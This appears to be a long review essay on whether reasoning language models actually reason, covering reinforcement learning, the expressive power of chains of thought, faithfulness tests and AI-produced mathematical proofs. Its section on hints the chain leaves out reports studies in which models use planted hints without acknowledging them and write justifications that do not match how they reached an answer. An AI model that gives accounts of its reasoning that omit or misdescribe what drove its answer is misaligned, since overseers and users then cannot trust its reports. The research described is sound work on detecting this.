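*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports the idea that random rewards can bring out existing habits. In one experiment, the rewards were random and the training questions were strings of random tokens, so neither contained any information about correctness. Results for OLMo, Qwen and Llama models still differed sharply depending on whether the questions came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The instruction apparently prompted the models to behave as they would on a real problem,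 and some of the random updates strengthened that behaviour.

These results discredit higher MATH-500 scores from Qwen2.5 models as evidence. Only correct rewards worked on new problems, so the results do not show that correct rewards are unnecessary. They also complicate the sceptics' case, because Yue and colleagues relied heavily on Qwen2.5 models, and a base model that has memorised solutions will eventually produce them if it gets enough tries. Some of the ability they found in the base models may have been memorisation. But that would not explain their similar results with Llama, which showed far less contamination.

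### Are base models even trying to answer?

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) question all such comparisons in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*. A base model continues text plausibly, and the plausible continuation of a question is not always the right answer. A textbook may give a wrong answer to explain a common mistake, and Chan and colleagues found examples of this in a public collection of training text. When a base model answers wrongly, it may be imitating such a passage rather than failing to solve the problem.

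A model can also reach a correct answer without valid reasoning. Chan and colleagues describe a known circuit that suppresses names the text has repeated and outputs the one that remains. Such a circuit would correctly complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with C, but it would also complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with C, which does not follow.

They conclude that we cannot assume findings about base models hold for models trained further to answer correctly. This warning is fair and applies to several results on both sides of the dispute. Lu and colleagues found that base models failed most tasks without examples in the prompt, and Nikankin and colleagues found their "bag of heuristics" for arithmetic in base models, so neither result automatically applies to a reasoning model.

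Training a model to predict text can reward it for learning to reason, because the most plausible text after a correct partial proof is usually the next correct step. Chan and colleagues therefore go too far when they call a base model's good reasoning "purely incidental" to its training. Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board was also a by-product of learning to predict moves, and the network used it to make its predictions. Further training starts from the base model's weights, and Yue and colleagues found that their base and further-trained models solved largely the same problems, which suggests that much of what the base model learned survives.

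The argument does change how to interpret the gains from reinforcement learning. Some of the rise from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the AIME may come from the model learning to favour correct answers instead of imitating all kinds of mathematical text, including bad answers.

### Is "elicited, not created" a debunking?

The claim that R1-Zero discovered self-correction from rewards alone has been debunked. DeepSeek itself concludes that pretrained models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks" and that reinforcement learning unlocks it, which is closer to the sceptics' view than the phrase "aha moment" suggests.

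Yue and colleagues' result places the origin of the reasoning at an earlier stage of training, but it does not debunk the claim that the models reason. If a base model can already write a correct chain of thought for a hard problem, it acquired that ability while learning to predict text, which is what the original claim of emergence was about. To use the result against emergent reasoning, a critic would also have to show that the base model's successes come from luck or memory. In that case, the base model's lead at large *k* would no longer show that the ability was there before reinforcement learning.

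Whether reasoning was "already there" also depends on how many tries the base model gets. Yue and colleagues point out that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of tries, but nobody would say that a random typist can do mathematics. The phrase is more reasonable at 256 tries, but a person with a new problem has no answer key for picking the one correct attempt out of 256. A model that usually gets the answer right on the first try can help that person in a way its base model cannot.

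Researchers have not settled whether reinforcement learning can also produce methods that a base model would never find. The studies that found a limit used models of at most 32 billion parameters and far less training than the leading companies can afford. Those companies do not publish their base models, so outsiders cannot run the same comparison on the strongest reasoning models.

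## Is the written chain of thought the reasoning that produces the answer?

Reinforcement learning on checked answers rewards only the final answer, so it does not require the written steps to be correct or to match what the network computed. Writing the steps might still help, either because of what they mean or just because the extra tokens let the network do more computation. Even steps that help could leave out or misdescribe part of the computation. A chain of thought is called faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

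### Why writing things down adds computing power

Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it could not update the board one move at a time. Every transformer has a similar limit when it must answer immediately. Writing an intermediate result lets the model use that result in another pass through its layers.

Suppose five cups stand in the order ABCDE, and each move takes the leftmost of three neighbouring cups and puts it to the right of the other two. Applying this to the first three cups gives BCADE, then to the last three BCDEA, then to the first three again CDBEA. Someone who writes down each new order needs only the latest order and the next move to work out the following one, whereas a network that must answer immediately has to combine all the moves in a fixed number of layers.

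In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a chain adds, depending on its length relative to the input length, *n*. Without a chain, a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve. A chain proportional to log *n* adds little. A chain proportional to *n* lets a transformer imitate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once and tracks which of a fixed number of states it is in, as the cup problem requires. If the chain can grow as any fixed power of *n*, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the chain, it can simulate any Turing machine, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

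The proofs of what a transformer can do with a chain of thought assume idealised attention and a slightly modified architecture. The claim that it cannot do the same without a chain depends on standard conjectures in complexity theory. The results also describe what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights, and training may not produce that setting.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested trained networks on a problem like the cup problem, with 60 possible arrangements. Four-layer transformers that wrote down every arrangement were always right on lists of up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, about the same as the 1.7 per cent expected from random guessing.

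Networks trained to answer without a chain of thought could follow about 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight, so a deep enough network can track a short list of moves without a chain. When the chains skipped some of the arrangements, the networks could only guess. The theory does not predict this failure, because a four-layer network can combine several moves in one pass. The failure probably reflects a limit of the training.

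He and colleagues also restated the problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object, and gave it to the open model Qwen3-32B. With its full chain of thought, the model was right 62 per cent of the time after four rotations and 29 per cent after eight. With filler or no chain, it was never right more than 3 per cent of the time. The chain made the task possible for this model, though the model still often failed.

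### Dots instead of words

If a chain of thought helped only by adding tokens, meaningless tokens should work just as well. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, using a four-layer model with 34 million parameters and a puzzle called 3SUM. The model receives a list of digit strings and must decide whether any three add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0.

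On lists of 12 strings, the model answered 100 per cent of questions correctly when a row of dots separated the question from the answer, and 66 per cent without the dots, which is close to chance. At each dot, the network can add one pair of strings, and the next layer can look for a third string that completes the sum. To check that the dots held useful results, Pfau and colleagues froze all but the last attention layer of a trained network and retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98 per cent with about 60 per cent of the dots.

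On a second puzzle, which involved pairs of disguised strings, the model scored 93.6 per cent with filler, 95.1 per cent with a written chain and 78.7 per cent with neither.

These results are consistent with the theory, which Merrill also helped to develop. The network can check all the pairs in 3SUM at once, but each arrangement of the cups depends on the one before. Dots let a network do more work in parallel but do not add sequential steps, so transformers with dots still cannot solve problems outside TC⁰.

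The models also had to learn to use the dots. Half of their training examples included written chains listing the sums of the pairs. A model trained only on dots did no better than one trained without them. In eight of nine runs, training on chains whose later steps depended on earlier results also failed to teach the models to use dots. Ordinary written reasoning has many such dependencies, which may be why Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler.

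Some newer models gain a little from filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that filler raised DeepSeek V3's score from 61 to 70 per cent on two-step questions about the positions of letters, and Kimi K2's from 27.3 to 35.6 per cent on adding two remembered numbers. The filler helped only when it came after the question.

Filler is a poor substitute for a real chain of thought on mathematics problems. When He and colleagues replaced the chains of four open reasoning models with filler, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME. Part of the loss may come from putting the models in a situation they weren't trained for, but a loss this large is hard to explain if the content of the chain doesn't affect the answer.

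### Search records from the wrong maze

A chain can also consist of sensible-looking steps that are unrelated to the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example included a record of the steps taken by A*, a standard search algorithm that explores squares in order of the distance travelled so far plus an estimate of the distance left. A program could therefore check every step the models wrote.

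For other models, the researchers shuffled the records, so that each maze came with the search of a different maze but its own correct path. These are the percentages of new mazes that the models solved:

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Correct records | Swapped records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Without loops | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Without loops | Open caves | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Randomly placed walls | Randomly placed walls | 56.2 | 89.1 |
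| Randomly placed walls | Open caves | 62.1 | 95.4 |

A model trained on loop-free mazes without search records solved 10 per cent of such mazes. Training a model to write search records helped greatly, and records from the wrong maze helped at least as much as records from the right one in nearly every test. Fine-tuning Qwen3 8B, an existing language model, gave broadly similar results.

Accuracy dropped when only some of the records were swapped, then recovered as the swapped share approached 100 per cent. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than meaning. Another possible explanation is that a network trained only on irrelevant records learns to ignore their content and use the extra tokens as it would use dots, while a network trained on a mixture cannot determine which records to use.

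The experiment shows that the improvement did not require useful content. It does not show that the models trained on correct records made no use of them, because those are different models. The task also lets a network work step by step in the answer itself, which is a long list of moves written one at a time. In the cup problem, the answer is a single token, so all the written steps have to be in the chain.

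Even models trained on correct records sometimes wrote an invalid record before a correct path. For the model trained on randomly placed walls, 19 per cent of correct paths followed an invalid record. Rare errors could explain this figure, because a single wrong operation makes a record invalid. If each record had 500 operations, an error rate of 0.04 per cent per operation would make about 18 per cent of records invalid (1 − 0.9996⁵⁰⁰).

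The results after reinforcement learning are harder to explain as slips. The same model's accuracy rose from 56 to 89 per cent, while the share of its correct paths that came after a valid record fell from 81 to 43 per cent. For mazes without loops, that share stayed at about 98 per cent. Rewarding only the answer can therefore make the written steps worse while the answers improve, but it does not always do so.

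### Which sentences change the answer?

Full-size reasoning models write in ordinary language, so no program can check each step as it can with A*. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured instead how much each step affects the answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how far its confidence in its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, and averaged the sizes of the two effects:

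score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Zhao and colleagues score each step by how much changing it moves the model's confidence, averaged over two cases. A step that moves confidence by 20 percentage points in one case and 10 in the other scores 0.15. They call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less, which is half a percentage point at most. On MATH problems, nearly 60 per cent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35 per cent of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30 per cent of Nemotron3-Super-120B's.

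Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps did little harm to accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps lowered it quickly. A smaller Nemotron model, fine-tuned on chains shortened this way, kept its 88 per cent accuracy on MATH while its chains shrank from 732 to 488 tokens. These figures give a reduction of one third, not the 66 per cent stated in the paper's abstract.

Some decorative steps were checks of earlier work. When Zhao and colleagues put errors into the earlier steps, a model sometimes wrote a correct check but did not use it. Shifting the model's internal activations in a particular direction made it use the check in up to about 51 per cent of such cases. So whether a model uses a written step depends partly on its internal state, which a reader cannot see in the text.

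But a sentence can score low without being decorative. A correct calculation that confirms an earlier result may leave the answer unchanged because the answer was already right. The method also makes the model answer immediately, so it doesn't measure how a sentence would have changed what the model wrote next.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. For each problem, they took one successful and one failed chain of thought, which averaged 144 sentences each. For each sentence, they had the model generate 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started from just before it, then compared the final answers. In the second set, they counted only continuations whose replacement sentence differed in meaning from the original.

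Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the answers most. Calculations mattered less, although they had ranked highest when the researchers forced the model to answer immediately. A calculation may be essential to the answer and still score low on this measure if the plan before it makes the model almost certain to carry it out.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. A sentence that prompts the model to recheck the first digit can determine the answer even if it contains no arithmetic.

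Bogdan and colleagues studied only twenty chains, and they chose problems on which the model's answer varied, where a single sentence is most likely to change the outcome. Their result still rules out the view that chains are just commentary on an answer already settled, though many of the other sentences may be useless.

He and colleagues also found that shuffling the sentences of a finished chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points, whereas shuffling its individual tokens reduced accuracy as much as erasing the chain. A finished chain usually includes a sentence that states the answer, so the model only has to find it. With only the first half of its chain, Qwen3-32B solved 33 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems, and that half already contained the answer for 38 per cent. The order of the steps therefore matters while the model is writing them, but much less once it has written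 the answer.

### Hints that the chain leaves out

A chain can affect the answer and still omit something that affected it more. To test for this, researchers ask a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the chain mentions it. Zhao and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) as showing that models can rely on a hint without acknowledging it.

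Reasoning models do better on this test than earlier models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) used multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When a cue had influenced the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. R1's explanations still omitted a known cause for about two in five of these answers.

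How often a model mentions a hint also depends on whether the hint is helpful or harmful. *Lie to Me* (2026), a later study of reasoning models, describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A single percentage for a model's faithfulness can therefore be misleading.

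Planted hints are artificial, but unfaithful chains also occur without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for them on standard benchmarks, for example by asking pairs of opposite yes-or-no questions. If a model says yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, and argues differently each time, at least one argument is probably a justification for an answer it reached another way. Reasoning models did this less than other models, but still did it.

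It is unclear whether more training will make chains of thought more faithful. Chua and Evans found evidence that reward models, networks trained to score a model's responses, make chains less faithful. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning encourages faithful chains.

These tests mostly detect omissions, and they use questions that a model can often answer without a chain. On such questions, a model can reach an answer first and then write a justification for it. It has much less opportunity to do this when it needs the written steps to reach the answer. But even then, as He and colleagues stress, their theorems require only that a chain contain the necessary information, which could be in a code that people cannot understand.

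### The case against calling it thinking

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), from the same group that ran the maze experiments, argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that researchers should stop calling these texts "thinking". They say the word is wishful, has little evidence behind it, gives users false confidence and may send research in fruitless directions.

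People say "aha" when something suddenly becomes clear to them. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a language model has no internal state that could change in this way, and that writing "aha" only adds one token to its context. They are right that the word doesn't prove the model has realized anything, and DeepSeek's base model was already writing it before reinforcement learning. But denying any internal state goes too far. Claude 3.5 Haiku represented a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it, so a model could also represent an error it has found before it writes "wait".

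Besides the maze results, they report that models fine-tuned on wrong intermediate steps with right answers did better at question answering than models fine-tuned on correct steps. They also say that no theory connects the meaning of the steps to the solution. Both results show that correct steps are not always needed, but they come from models trained on particular kinds of record. Later theorems by He and colleagues supply part of that theory by proving that on some problems the answer has to depend on the chain's content. They do not prove that the content has to mean what it appears to mean.

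In the group's study, seeing a chain of thought or a summary of one made participants more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Participants could not check the answers themselves, as is often true of people who ask a model for help. This is the paper's most secure point because it doesn't depend on what happens inside the model. It also applies to the summaries that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users instead of the full chain.

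Kambhampati and colleagues object to treating the length of a chain as a measure of effort. A model trained on complex mazes solved only 5 of 100 trivial ones with no walls between start and goal, and it often kept writing until it reached its length limit. On mazes like those it had trained on, though, longer searches went with longer chains, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Length is therefore a poor guide to difficulty on unfamiliar problems, though it can track difficulty on familiar ones.

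The paper's conclusion is narrower than its title. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that intermediate tokens improve performance and are sometimes meaningful to human readers, but deny that they must be. They advise users to trust a solution only after checking the solution itself. They exempt research into how the tokens help the model, such as *Thought Anchors*, and commands that a model sends to other software, which the software must be able to interpret.

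### Can a model reason without reporting it?

A model with an unfaithful chain may still be reasoning. The network that solved 3SUM with dots in place of written steps still compared the strings and found the right triple. Claude 3.5 Haiku linked Dallas to Texas, and Texas to its capital, Austin, without writing "Texas". In both cases the intermediate results were in the network's activations rather than its text.

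People also give wrong accounts of their own thinking. Kambhampati and colleagues cite *Telling more than we can know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, to support the point that explanations given afterwards may reveal little about the mental process. A shopper who picks an item because of where it lies on the table may sincerely say they chose it for its quality. Nobody concludes from such mistakes that people cannot reason. Claude's false explanation about carrying the 1 is the same kind of mistake, because it also came after the answer.

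A chain of thought written before the answer is closer to the working on a sheet of paper. A pupil who multiplies two long numbers by hand does not write down how they remembered that 7 × 8 is 56, but the digits they write are still part of the calculation. Another pupil might copy the answer from a neighbour and then fill in working that looks much the same. Reading the page will not always show which pupil did the calculation, but changing a digit halfway through and asking each of them to carry on might.

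The comparison with people removes an argument against reasoning in models, but it isn't evidence that they reason. A model that ignores its written steps may have reasoned internally, recalled the answer or guessed, and the unfaithful text is equally compatible with all three. Erasing the chain can narrow down the possibilities. If the model still gets the answer, the text may have been a justification for something it could already work out or remember. If it does no better than guessing, as on the cup problem, it needed the chain to reach the answer, whether or not the words describe what it did.

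## Why do researchers still disagree after AI has proved famous conjectures?

Readers can judge a mathematical proof without knowing how its author found it, because every step is written down. So proofs are useful evidence about models whose chains of thought are unreliable or hidden. In 2026, AI models proved several famous conjectures and disproved others. These results settled some questions about reasoning, but not how the models reason.

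### Points, groups and colourings

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows barely faster than *n*, or more exactly, no faster than n^(1+ε) for any ε above zero. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI disproved the conjecture.

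According to Quanta Magazine, the model produced the proof in one shot. The magazine asked Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI whether other software had helped, such as Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Bubeck replied that the model reasons as a person would, and that people don't use Lean when they reason. After the model finished, two experts used another OpenAI model to rewrite its chain of thought as the summary OpenAI published.

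OpenAI announced ten more results in August. Gowers (2026) picks out two of them in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*. One is the first known example of a group that is not "sofic", which means roughly that rearrangements of finitely many objects cannot approximate it. The other is about giving every pair of guests at a party one of *k* colours. If there are enough guests, some three of them must have the same colour for all three of their pairs. This takes 6 guests with two colours and 17 with three. The new result is that the number of guests needed grows faster than any exponential in *k*. Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, had not necessarily expected to see that problem solved in his lifetime.

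### Are models mainly good at counterexamples?

Gowers noticed that models had solved almost all of their most famous problems by finding counterexamples. The party problem fits the pattern too, because showing that the number is large requires constructing colourings that avoid such a trio. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* explains that this might matter because a counterexample is a single object, so the searcher can keep guessing until one works, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

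The distinction between finding a counterexample and proving a theorem is less clear than it sounds. Gowers gives the example of Vinogradov's theorem that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. One could say that Vinogradov found a counterexample to the claim that exceptions go on for ever, namely a number beyond which there are none. Nobody describes it that way, because all the work is in proving the result for every larger odd number. A counterexample can also need a long proof that it works. *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) compares two that AI found, one to a question of Grothendieck's that took about a thousand lines to verify and one to a question of Erdős's that took about a million.

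If tireless guessing were the main strength of these models, they should do very well at finding elliptic curves of high rank. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is the number of independent fractional solutions needed, apart from a finite set of special ones, to build all the rest. Setting a record takes only one curve, which a calculation can confirm. Bischoff reported in September, in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*, that Claude took days to beat a record that mathematicians had spent years on.

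Three people, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li, had retaken the record by 17 October, according to a Mastodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026). The record table *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists the 32 independent points on their curve. Elkies and Klagsbrun had set the earlier human record, 29, in 2024, building on methods that Elkies developed in 2006. Nobody knows whether ranks have a limit. Each extra point makes suitable curves much rarer, so a gain of three is respectable, but it is modest for a search so well suited to repeated guessing, and the autumn's more dramatic results were proofs.

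### What Claude and Alpöge each did

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, a standard formula estimates this number to within about 1.1 million. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had produced a new partial result.

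On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof made with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge set out to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and found the right place to apply them in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

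The proof is based on an argument by Stepanov that settles a related problem about functions instead of whole numbers. That argument relies on multiplicity, which is hard to find among whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude proposed a chain of √X steps for a sum of length X, and Alpöge expected this to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Alpöge's timeline of the advances runs from 6 October to 16 November.

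The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. A computer can check that the proof establishes its formal statement, but Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, stresses that somebody still has to confirm that the statement expresses the intended mathematics. Here the statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies that Alpöge's theorem is exactly that statement and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that all 175,187 modules compile and that the main theorems rest on only three standard axioms.

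These checks make it certain that the hypothesis is true, but they do not show why. According to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), Alpöge published no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler, probably very soon.

### A proof with less guidance

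On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture compares two ways of reducing a square table of numbers to a single number, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Written out this way, each needs about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products for a table with 20 rows, but a shortcut gives the determinant in only thousands of steps. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026), the new result shows that no comparably fast method exists for the permanent, as Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979.

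Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the bounds. For a table with *n* rows, Anthropic's proof shows that any method built from additions and multiplications needs at least this many, where *c* is some positive constant:

exp(c · (log n)^(4/3))

OpenAI's proof has 5/4 instead of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed every fixed power of *n*, since n^k equals exp(k · log n), but they remain far below the roughly 2ⁿ steps that the best known method takes.

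*两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026) reports that Anthropic credits an internal research version of Claude with finding the proof, writing the paper and translating it into Lean. It quotes Cambridge computer scientist Tom Gur as saying that the advance goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had. Aaronson also describes a paper from that week on a decades-old problem about finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. That paper says AI "entirely generated" the main ideas, which its three human authors then checked and simplified.

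### What the proofs rule out

No one had written these proofs before, so the models cannot have recalled them, but they could have recalled the methods. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, wrote in May that the systems were mostly rehashing techniques from the literature. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorted the results up to then into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. Those descriptions were fair at the time, but the two November proofs are not counterexamples, and both Alpöge and Gur describe ideas in them that go beyond known techniques. Much good human mathematics also comes from finding new uses for known techniques.

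Critics could also wonder whether companies were advertising whichever famous problems happened to be easy for AI. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, arguing that this objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as a test more often than any other problem.

The proofs also refute the idea that a language model's small errors must pile up until any long argument fails. An author who made one mistake per million lines would have about a 1 in 24 million chance of writing 17 million lines without a mistake. Claude and Alpöge must therefore have found and corrected mistakes as they wrote, as people do when they work without AI, though not always successfully. Torres reports that on the day the Riemann proof came out, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI, and readers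 using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

But the system that succeeded included a checker as well as a model. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 steps and a model's proposal for each step is right one time in ten. Without a checker, the model has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of getting every step right. If software rejects every wrong step, the model needs about 10,000 proposals. Real searches are much harder, because Lean only checks whether a step is valid, and a valid step may not help complete the proof. Still, models with very different error rates could produce a checked proof. Lean's filtering of errors can't explain the unit distance result if, as Bubeck indicated, Lean wasn't used.

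### Reliability and unchecked answers

A list of solved problems does not give a failure rate. Measuring one requires someone else to choose the problems, as mathematicians did for a test called First Proof. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best of four systems in the June round solved six or seven of ten research problems, while ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five. The winning system was built on the same ChatGPT model but could consult other models when it got stuck, so part of the difference came from the software around the model. Both scores predate the autumn's results.

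Success on hard problems is also a surprisingly poor guide to performance on easy ones. In *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, Vatter, a mathematics professor, describes two models that solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. He says that even consumer versions could solve problems that take people years of study, yet often stumbled on basic logic, a pattern he had never seen in students. Cambridge Mathematics' *Can AI really do maths or is it just guessing cleverly* describes the unit distance result alongside a mistake on a basic counting task.

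Idrissi, who uses models in research, describes errors that are harder to spot, such as an extra assumption that slips into an otherwise sensible argument. To catch them, Idrissi gives a promising argument to two or three other models and asks for objections. Idrissi does not count their agreement as confirmation, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Lean, a proof checker, would catch such an error in a formal proof, but there is no equivalent for a legal opinion or a medical diagnosis.

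### Does it matter how the model got there?

Bubeck thinks discussing what the models can do is more productive than qualifying each success with an explanation of how they did it. Melanie Mitchell partly agrees. She told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models work, and compared them with AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein shapes, which scientists use without knowing which statistical associations it relies on. But Mitchell also wants "the right answer for the right reason", because otherwise people cannot trust a model when they cannot verify its answer.

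The worry that a model reached the right answer for the wrong reasons matters little for a checked proof, because the proof itself gives good reasons to believe the theorem, however the author found the proof. Mathematicians have always accepted lucky guesses, dreams and hunches as ways to discover results. The worry applies fully to answers that come without a proof, such as the puzzle grids that Claude filled in correctly by sorting colour codes.

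Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, instead wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. His standard matches the strictest of the three meanings of "reasoning", and the proofs provide little evidence of whether models meet it. A single success on the Riemann hypothesis does not show that a model can carry out a familiar procedure a thousand times without a mistake. Linzen's demand is compatible with Bubeck's enthusiasm, and tests could show how far current models meet that standard.

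### "Approximate retrieval"

Subbarao Kambhampati disagrees with Bubeck about what happens inside a reasoning model. His working hypothesis is that the model performs "approximate retrieval" from its training data, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the chain of thought adds text to the context that makes a good answer more likely to come next, much as people mumble to themselves to jog their memory. The text need not describe how the model reached its answer, and what it says hardly matters as long as it helps.

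The hypothesis explains why dots, or the record of a search through a different maze, can sometimes replace sensible steps. It also explains why progress has been fastest in mathematics and programming, where training can reward steps that lead to a verified answer. It fits other results less well, such as the cup problem, where the network needed the written arrangements themselves and text that only prompted recall would not have been enough.

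The new proofs make it harder to describe what the models do as "retrieval". Kambhampati can say that they retrieve fragments and stitch them together until a checker accepts the result. But mathematicians also remember lemmas and try combinations of them, so he needs a prediction that distinguishes the models from mathematicians. His explanation of the Apple puzzles predicts that models should still fail on problems much longer than their training prepared them for. He calls the recent achievements wondrous and does not consider his case settled.

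### Deep Blue or a general ability?

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but disputes the conclusions people drew from it. Marcus argues that current AI could not have produced the proof without Alpöge, and that the proof depended on Lean and on Mathlib's two million lines of mathematics, which people built up over years. Few other fields have anything like this. Marcus's closest comparison is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by methods that turned out to be of little use elsewhere.

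Alpöge's account supports the point about human guidance, but the need for it did not remain a general limit for long. The next day, Anthropic announced the VP ≠ VNP proof and credited all of it to Claude. Torres also notes that OpenAI had released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. The comparison with Deep Blue is weak in one respect, because IBM built Deep Blue to play chess, while Castelvecchi reports that many of the mathematical advances came from general-purpose models with no special mathematical training.

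Marcus also wrote that, as far as he had heard, the proof introduced no new techniques, though Alpöge's announcement had described "simple, new, Fourier-analytic ideas". The best part of the case is that if models improve fastest where software can check their work, their success in mathematics is a poor guide to how they will do in medicine or business. Researchers could test this by comparing progress on checkable and uncheckable tasks of similar difficulty.

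### A table of every conversation

No number of proofs would settle all of the disagreement. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Each time a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. Up to that length, it would converse as well as a person, but only by looking up its replies. Block concluded that behaviour alone does not settle whether a system is intelligent, because intelligence depends on how the system produces that behaviour.

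Nobody could build a complete lookup table of conversations. If ten different words could sensibly come next at every point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model is tiny by comparison, so it has to compute most of its answers from something more compact. It could still do this with general procedures, thousands of local rules or a mixture, as Othello-GPT and the arithmetic circuits show.

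Block's argument is philosophical, and no experiment could refute it, but researchers can test which kind of process a particular model uses. They have identified the process for a few short tasks, including the swap from Texas to California in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The published circuits cover tasks far smaller than a research proof.

### Calling the program G0034

Other disputes are about words. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", the habit of giving parts of a program names such as UNDERSTAND. A researcher who does this assumes what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott suggested calling that part G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

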